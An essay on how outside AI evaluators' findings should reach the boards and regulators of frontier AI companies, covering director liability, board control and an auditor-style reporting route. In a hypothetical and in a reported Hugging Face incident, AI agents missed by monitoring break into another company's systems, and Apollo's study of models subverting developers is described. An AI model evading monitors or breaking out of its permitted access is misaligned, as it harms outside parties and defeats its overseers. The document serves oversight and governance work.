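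Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with no safety reporting to its board has a 10% chance of a serious incident, and that a shareholder claim after the incident has a 20% chance of surviving dismissal. The directors then have a 2% chance of facing a claim that survives dismissal. If they receive evaluators' findings and act on them, the chance of an incident might fall to 6% and the claim's chance of survival to 5%, for an overall chance of 0.3%. If they receive the findings and ignore them, the chance of an incident stays at 10%, but the claim's chance of survival rises to 50%, for an overall chance of 5%. On these numbers, directors would be safer not receiving the findings only if they expected to ignore serious ones more than about a third of the time.

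But many AI companies already have a safety committee that hears from management. Suppose having that committee is enough to reduce the claim's chance of survival to 5%, and the incident is still 10% likely. Without direct reporting, the overall chance of an incident followed by a surviving claim is then 0.5%, and direct reporting makes the directors worse off if they ignore more than about 4% of the findings. The legal argument for direct reporting is therefore much stronger for a board like Boeing's in 2018 than for one that already gets regular, if filtered, reports. A director on the second kind of board who cared only about avoiding lawsuits might reasonably decline the evaluator's report.

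### One finding, four responses

At the hypothetical company, nine of the agents that the monitoring system misses have a network connection. The safety committee receives the evaluator's report in March. In July, one of the nine agents breaks into another company's systems. Customers leave the hypothetical company, its value falls by a fifth, and its shareholders ask for the committee's minutes.

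Suppose the committee had ordered management to disconnect the nine agents, set a deadline for extending the monitoring, and asked the evaluator to repeat its test, but management missed one agent and that agent caused the incident. The shareholders would have a good argument that the repair was poor but almost no argument that the directors acted in bad faith, because courts don't treat a failed attempt to fix a problem as a decision to ignore it.

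Alternatively, the committee might have disputed the finding. Management told it that the nine agents could reach only an internal test server, and the committee's own security adviser agreed after examining the connections. The directors accepted the risk for five months while management finished another project, and they recorded their reasons. They turned out to be wrong, but they had considered the warning and made a business decision. Delaware courts normally defer to such decisions. The record must show a real discussion, though, because a one-line dismissal of a finding that the evaluator had tested 50 times would offer less protection.

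Boards often do something in between. For example, the committee accepts management's promise to extend monitoring within 30 days and never asks about it again. The 2026 Boeing ruling would help these directors if management had reported steady work on the problem. Their position would be considerably worse if management had done nothing and a second evaluator's report in May repeated the finding.

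Finally, the committee might have done nothing. The report appears in its March papers, but the minutes don't mention it and management never replied. Directors fear this case because the warning was specific, came from a qualified outsider, and described the exact gap through which the agent escaped. They could still say that they overlooked it among 80 other findings, because overlooking something is careless but not necessarily disloyal. That defence would be embarrassing, and it would be weaker if the evaluator had put the finding on the first page.

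The company's legal duties could change these results. If the company had published a framework under California law promising to monitor every agent, the committee in the second example could not treat the gap purely as a business risk. The committee would need to bring the company back into compliance, or at least get competent legal advice on whether it had broken the law.

### Who might sue an AI company's directors?

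Shareholders have started to sue directors and executives over AI, but the early cases are mostly about copyright and disclosure. In April 2026 a pension fund sued Adobe's chief executive and other executives over the use of copyrighted works to develop AI. AI Law Wiki's *News Adobe Shareholder Derivative Suit 2026* (2026) calls this the first derivative suit of its kind. The suit against Microsoft's directors, filed on 30 June, alleges that they knowingly allowed copyright infringement. The D&O Diary's *Digital Ad Analytic Firm Hit with AI-Related Disclosure Suit* (2025) describes a derivative suit alleging that DoubleVerify, an advertising analytics company, could not adequately distinguish human visitors from bots.

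None of these cases concerns a dangerous capability or an escape like the attack on Hugging Face, and a data breach is a closer parallel. In November 2025, a breach at the online retailer Coupang affected more than 33 million customer accounts, and investors filed a derivative suit in early January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coupang Executives Hit With Investor Suit Over Record Data Leak* (2026). An AI company with publicly traded shares could expect a similar suit within weeks of a serious incident, whether or not its directors had seen an evaluator's report.

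OpenAI and Anthropic have had fewer potential plaintiffs because their shares have not traded publicly. Large private investors often prefer to complain to the chief executive, and they may not want to lower the value of their own stake by suing. A stock market listing, such as the one Anthropic has filed for, brings in thousands of shareholders and the law firms that represent them. Directors' exposure to lawsuits could therefore rise considerably even if their oversight stays the same.

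Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors somewhat more freedom to act on a finding when doing so is expensive. If the committee disconnects its agents and loses two weeks of work, a shareholder will find it hard to argue that the committee should have put profit first. Delaware also lets shareholders sue over the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. But the ordinary duty of oversight still applies, and smaller shareholders can sue over it.

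OpenAI's position is more complicated because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of a non-profit. A non-profit has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit, but state attorneys general oversee charities, and one might investigate a committee that received a serious finding and did nothing.

Other states offer directors different protection. In Nevada, a director generally has to pay damages only for a breach that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they bring a derivative suit, which would mean billions of dollars' worth at the largest technology companies. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have tried to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. A frontier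 AI company that moved would reduce the legal risk of receiving findings, but it would also reduce the legal pressure to respond to them. (Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Delaware's cases don't govern its directors directly.)

### A safe harbour for directors who listen

US regulators have dealt with a smaller version of this fear. When listed companies had to disclose whether their audit committee included a financial expert, some people worried that nobody would accept the title because a court might expect more of an expert than of other directors. In 2003 the SEC adopted a safe harbour under which naming someone as the financial expert does not increase that person's duties or liability, or reduce those of the other directors.

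A legislature could easily adopt a version of the SEC's financial-expert rule for directors with AI expertise, and it would help companies recruit them. But it wouldn't answer the objection that direct reporting exposes directors to liability for what they learn. The SEC's rule protects directors from added liability for being named a financial expert, but not from liability for reading about a fraud and keeping quiet.

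A safe harbour for evaluators' findings would have to limit when directors' knowledge of a finding can be used against them. Delaware could provide that receiving a finding is not evidence of bad faith if the board or its committee discusses it within, say, 30 days, records a decision with reasons, and checks on any repair it has ordered. Directors who rejected the finding would still qualify, as long as they took these steps.

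The safe harbour law would mostly restate what the Boeing rulings already imply, so it might not change many verdicts. Its value would be in letting a board's lawyer reassure directors more firmly before the first report arrived. At the moment, the lawyer can tell them that they will very probably be safe if they respond sensibly, but a nervous director would find a statute with a deadline more reassuring. The legislature would need to exclude knowing violations of the law and define carefully what counts as a decision. If a committee could qualify by voting every quarter to "note" the evaluator's findings, the safe harbour would protect the very directors whom the duty of oversight is meant to hold accountable.

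## Would the board act, and what if it did not?

A board can receive a clear finding, understand it and still leave the decision to the chief executive. Direct reporting will change what a company does only if the directors have the power to overrule management and are willing to use it. At some frontier AI companies, a founder can replace directors who try to overrule management. Financial auditors have a procedure for boards that fail to act, which ends with a report to a government regulator. AI evaluators could copy parts of that procedure.

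### Who can overrule the chief executive?

OpenAI has the clearest written powers of oversight. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the commercial company but appoints and removes all its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so if the committee believed an evaluator's warning, it could stop the release without showing that management had broken a rule.

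The committee gets involved late, though. Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to reverse that decision or intervene before it is made.

In 2024 heise questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI has since kept the chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial company's board and given Paul Christiano no vote there, but many of the Foundation's other directors still serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

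Anthropic divides control between its trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in November, says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the company has a trust because the law on public benefit corporations doesn't make directors accountable to the public.

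Trustees who learned of an alarming finding could not stop a release themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either, though they could replace directors, who might then do so. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. Anthropic's directors could order a delay anyway, because Delaware law gives a board general authority over the company's business. Somebody would have to put the question on their agenda, however.

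The vote could be close. Suppose the three directors whom the founders elect always side with management, and each of the trust's four directors has an independent 80% chance of voting to delay a release after reading an evaluator's report. A delay would need all four of their votes, and the chance of that is only 41%. If one of the other three directors had a 50% chance of voting for the delay, the chance of a delay would rise to 61%. An evaluator should therefore want the whole board to hear a serious finding, including the directors who seem least sympathetic.

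Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees will hold a class of shares that lets them vote on only certain matters. OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023 and helped reverse their board's decision, and Anthropic's staff would have a formal way to do something similar.

Anthropic is also exempt from some of the stock exchange's usual rules because the trust controls the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. An evaluator who wants to reach someone outside management could write to Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, as well as to the safety and risk committee.

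The founders' special voting share has precedents at other companies, according to the headline of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds most of the votes. Musk controls xAI. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half of the votes, but Sundar Pichai is chief executive. Alphabet's directors could overrule him if the founders supported them or stayed out of it.

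None of these three companies appears to have given an independent body a veto like the one at OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies' published safety policies generally leave unclear who makes the final decision or can block it. Meta has an Oversight Board whose members hold no other position at the company and whose decisions it must follow, but that body rules on posts on Meta's platforms. It at least shows that a founder-controlled company can agree to let outsiders overrule it on some matters.

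| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Safety and Security Committee, under an explicit power |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four; shareholders choose three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes | The board; the trust only by replacing directors |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with two founders holding about half of the votes | The board, if the founders don't object |
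| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | The board, until Zuckerberg replaces it |
| xAI | Musk | Probably nobody for long |

Power over releases would not close the monitoring gap in the hypothetical case, because those agents work inside the company and there is no release to halt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running in an internal test. OpenAI's committee could probably use its power over safety procedures, for example to require that no agent run unmonitored. It is less certain that this power would let it pause a training run. A company could avoid arguing over this in an emergency by stating in the committee's charter that the committee can stop training and internal use as well as releases, and by naming the engineer who must carry out the order.

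### Would directors use their power?

OpenAI's directors did act in November 2023, when they removed Sam Altman, but four days later he was back and most of them were leaving. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), directors like these hurt both the investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. The board members who cared about safety have gone, leading safety researchers have left, and Altman is still there. The paper also argues that the people who now guard OpenAI's mission are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023.

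Directors who remember this may well hesitate, but dismissing a chief executive is unusually drastic. Delaying a release by two weeks or disconnecting nine agents is much less likely to cause a revolt. OpenAI's committee can now delay a release without removing anyone, which is a real improvement on having to choose between dismissing the chief executive and reprimanding them.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has used this power. Aprill noted that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. If the committee has never blocked a release, management may have brought it only safe models, or the committee may have approved whatever it was given.

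### What a report can do when the founder has the votes

A founder who controls most of the votes can eventually get rid of directors who resist him. Reporting directly to the board can still help, because the founder may not know about the problem either. Like other chief executives, Zuckerberg and Musk hear about problems through a chain of managers, and their staff may be even more reluctant to bring them bad news. The evaluator's report would describe the problem to the founder and the directors in the same words.

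The directors also keep their legal duties. If they insist on a repair and the founder refuses, they can record their objections in the minutes or resign. A listed company must generally disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how it operates. Most founders would find that disclosure embarrassing and might agree to a two-week repair to avoid it. The threat of resignation is weaker at a private company.

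But if the founder has read and understood the finding and decided to carry on, another meeting with the directors is unlikely to change much, and the evaluator has nobody left to persuade inside the company.

### How accountants go past the board

US law has dealt with this problem in financial auditing since 1996. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act covers an auditor who discovers that a client has probably broken the law. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), by the investigative office that works for Congress, sets out the procedure:

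1. The auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as possible, and makes sure that the audit committee or the board knows too.
2. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board or audit committee if three conditions hold. The illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not taken proper and timely action, and the auditor expects that failure to make it resign or depart from its standard report.
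3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

An auditor might discover, for example, that a company has been booking sales to customers that don't exist. The auditor tells the finance chief and the audit committee, and the finance chief promises to correct the accounts but doesn't. If the auditor then delivers its formal report to the board on a Monday, the board should notify the SEC by Tuesday. If the board doesn't, the auditor should do so by Wednesday.

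The procedure gives both management and the board a chance to fix the problem. But once the formal report arrives, the directors can't keep the matter within the company. They can only decide whether they will be the first to tell the SEC, and most would presumably prefer to be.

The SEC keeps the reports confidential because their purpose is to help it enforce the law. Its chief accountant's office logs each one and passes it to the enforcement division. SEC officials told GAO that they investigate every report.

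### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

Auditors and boards have rarely taken matters to the SEC. It received six reports by December 1999 and 23 more by 15 May 2003, or about four a year. Of the 29 companies, ten were under active investigation when GAO counted, and eight had already faced SEC action. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had fixed the problem after talking to officials. The reports aren't public, so outsiders can't easily update the count.

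The accountants' professional body said that, in most cases, management or the board acts promptly once someone brings an illegal act to its attention, so the auditor never has to go further. On this view, the last two steps work mainly as a threat. A finance chief who knows that the auditor will otherwise have to go to the SEC has a good reason to correct the accounts early.

Representative John Dingell, who had asked for the count, was not reassured. "The numbers are abysmal," he wrote in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases in its latest fiscal year, and roughly 140 of them involved accounting or auditing. Four reports a year looks small beside that. (The comparison is rough, since auditors hadn't necessarily detected the misconduct in those cases.)

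Auditors stayed silent in some cases. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. But some suspected failures turn out not to be real. GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) mentions seven earlier cases in which the SEC thought a report might have been necessary. The SEC later concluded that four showed no sign of illegal acts that required one.

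The total number of reports to the SEC can't settle the argument. Suppose auditors found 300 serious illegal acts. If companies dealt with 90% of them, auditors would have had to report the other 30. If companies dealt with only half, and auditors reported one in five of the rest, the SEC would also have received 30 reports. The first system works very well and the second badly, but to tell them apart, someone would have to examine a sample of audits in which the auditor found a problem and didn't report it.

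An AI version should therefore record the earlier steps too. Evaluators could publish how many findings they took to management, how many went on to the board and how many the company resolved at each stage. A small number of reports to the government would then be much easier to interpret.

### What an AI version would need

Section 10A is triggered by a probable illegal act, but many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. California's SB 53 helps a little by making it illegal for a company to break its own published safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would also be odd if a company could keep its evaluators from reporting to the government by promising less in its framework.

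The evaluator could instead apply three conditions modelled on those in section 10A: the finding is above the severity threshold the board approved, the company has missed the deadline for dealing with it, and the evaluator is unwilling to state that the safeguards are adequate. The last condition would discourage frivolous reports, because the evaluator would have to make the same judgement publicly under its own name.

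The hardest case is when a board has considered the finding and decided to accept the risk. An accountant reporting an illegal act doesn't face this problem, since a board has no right to accept one. Delaware's courts would probably respect a properly discussed decision to leave the nine connected agents running. But if an agent breaks into another company's systems, that company suffers the damage without having had a say in the decision. The evaluator should be able to tell the government when directors have accepted a serious risk on behalf of people outside the company, even if they did so carefully. The board can have the final decision on risks that fall mainly on the company's shareholders.

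Someone in government also has to be able to use the report. The SEC had accountants to read the reports, lawyers to investigate, and the power to take a company to court. If an evaluator sends a finding about agent monitoring to an office with no engineers, the office may ask the company what it means, which would give management another chance to explain it away.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, is one possible recipient. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should apply the law, describes a system that trusts companies to manage their risks and empowers government bodies to check their claims. It says the state still has to strengthen the field of outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A federal office might have more technical staff and better security.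 But a national government may also want a dangerous capability for its own purposes, so a report that a model is very good at hacking could make the government want to use it.

Charnock and colleagues propose that the contract name the government body in advance, define the threshold for going to it, and specify any information the evaluator must still leave out. Otherwise, an evaluator who has to choose between several agencies during an emergency, and is unsure whether the confidentiality clause allows it, may do nothing.

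### Would companies stop inviting evaluators?

A listed company must have an auditor, but an AI company can turn evaluators away. Charnock and colleagues doubt that a route from evaluators to the government will be easy to establish while companies can still refuse them.

The refusals could mean that fewer problems get fixed overall. Suppose eight of ten AI companies currently host evaluators and fix 70% of the serious problems the evaluators find. If each company has ten such problems, they fix 56 in total. Suppose the possibility of a report to the government then raises the rate to 90%. If one company withdraws, the remaining seven fix 63 problems, and the new rule has helped. If two withdraw, the remaining six fix only 54. The two that leave are also likely to have worse problems than average, so the real loss could be larger.

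The numbers are invented, but they give some reason to keep reports to government rare and predictable while evaluation is voluntary. A company that expects its board to deal with serious findings has little to fear from a rule that applies only when the board fails to, and more to fear from an evaluator who can contact an official at any time. Some companies might prefer a written procedure, since evaluators already talk to politicians and officials without one.

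If the law required outside evaluation, most of this objection would disappear. Companies could still hinder evaluators by limiting their access, but they couldn't avoid the government by keeping evaluators out altogether. A legislature that wants something like section 10A for AI should therefore require the evaluations first, or do both in the same law.

### Publishing the finding instead

Evaluators could also just publish their results, and boards and governments would read them along with everyone else. When Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, he wrote that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Notably, he did not ask the public to trust the committee instead.

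Publication lets other people act without the founders' consent, even if the directors are timid or a government office is incompetent. Customers can leave, researchers can check the evaluator's reasoning, and employees can ask their managers difficult questions. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors can react within minutes.

But outsiders get a less complete account than directors would. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded evaluations under the new commitments. Mowshowitz quotes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions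 and whether the models have tried to do so during internal use.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI had wider rights over the public report on the Hugging Face attack and could remove almost any non-public information from it.

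Apollo may not, however, publish information based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October and that nobody kept the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was a week without monitoring or a misunderstanding. Apollo could privately tell a director what the engineer said, which is a good reason to have direct reporting as well as publication.

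Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but thinks that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Publishing before the company has fixed the fault can also be dangerous. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. An AI evaluator could do the same, starting the period with a private report to the board. If the company still hadn't acted by the end, the evaluator might publish a bare notice that a serious finding about agent monitoring had gone unresolved for 90 days. Attackers would learn very little from the notice about how to exploit the gap, although it might encourage some to look for it.

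Financial regulation has a version of the bare notice too. At the time of GAO's count, a listed company had five business days to file a public form after its auditor resigned or was dismissed. The company had to disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor about accounting or the scope of the audit, and whether the auditor had said it could no longer rely on what management told it. The SEC received about 2,800 of these filings in fiscal 2002, many of them probably from former clients of Arthur Andersen, and used them to look for cases in which someone should have made a section 10A report.

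AI companies could now adopt a rule requiring them to announce within a week that an evaluator has left early or that they have cut its access. The evaluator could correct the announcement. A chief executive could still end the relationship after one bad report, but would have to disclose it. The rule would also help directors, who might otherwise learn only that the company was "reviewing its evaluation partners".

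### Protecting the people who go outside

An evaluator who goes to the government may face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Section 10A protects auditors from private lawsuits over statements in their reports to the SEC. AI evaluators would need similar protection in law, because a contract with the company can't prevent lawsuits by its customers or shareholders.

Until a legislature protects evaluators who report to the authorities, their contracts can provide some of that protection. Charnock and colleagues would have the contract protect evaluators from liability for work within the agreed scope, make exceptions to its confidentiality rules for reports to the authorities, and preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluators already have. They recognise that companies may worry about added liability, and that it is hard to define which events an evaluator may report.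 The contract could define these events partly by how the board responds. For example, it could protect any report about a finding that the directors had received in writing and left unanswered for 30 days.

A company can also harm an evaluator without a lawsuit, by no longer inviting it to do evaluations. A two-year access agreement that only the board can end would help, but not if the board itself failed to act. In that case the evaluator will probably lose the client, and its other funders should be prepared to cover the cost.

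The employees who help evaluators are more exposed. A week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The three wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside organisations in ways that had previously been normal. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. Their account is one side of a dispute and doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed them for working with evaluators.

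Still, the effect they describe could occur whatever the reason for the dismissals. An engineer who has seen METR's contact lose his job may decide to answer only the question the evaluator asked. The evaluator would then have less to report to the board, the government or the public, and might not notice the loss. A board that wants honest findings should ask evaluators in each private session whether staff have become more guarded, and whether anyone who helped them has since been dismissed or moved to other work.
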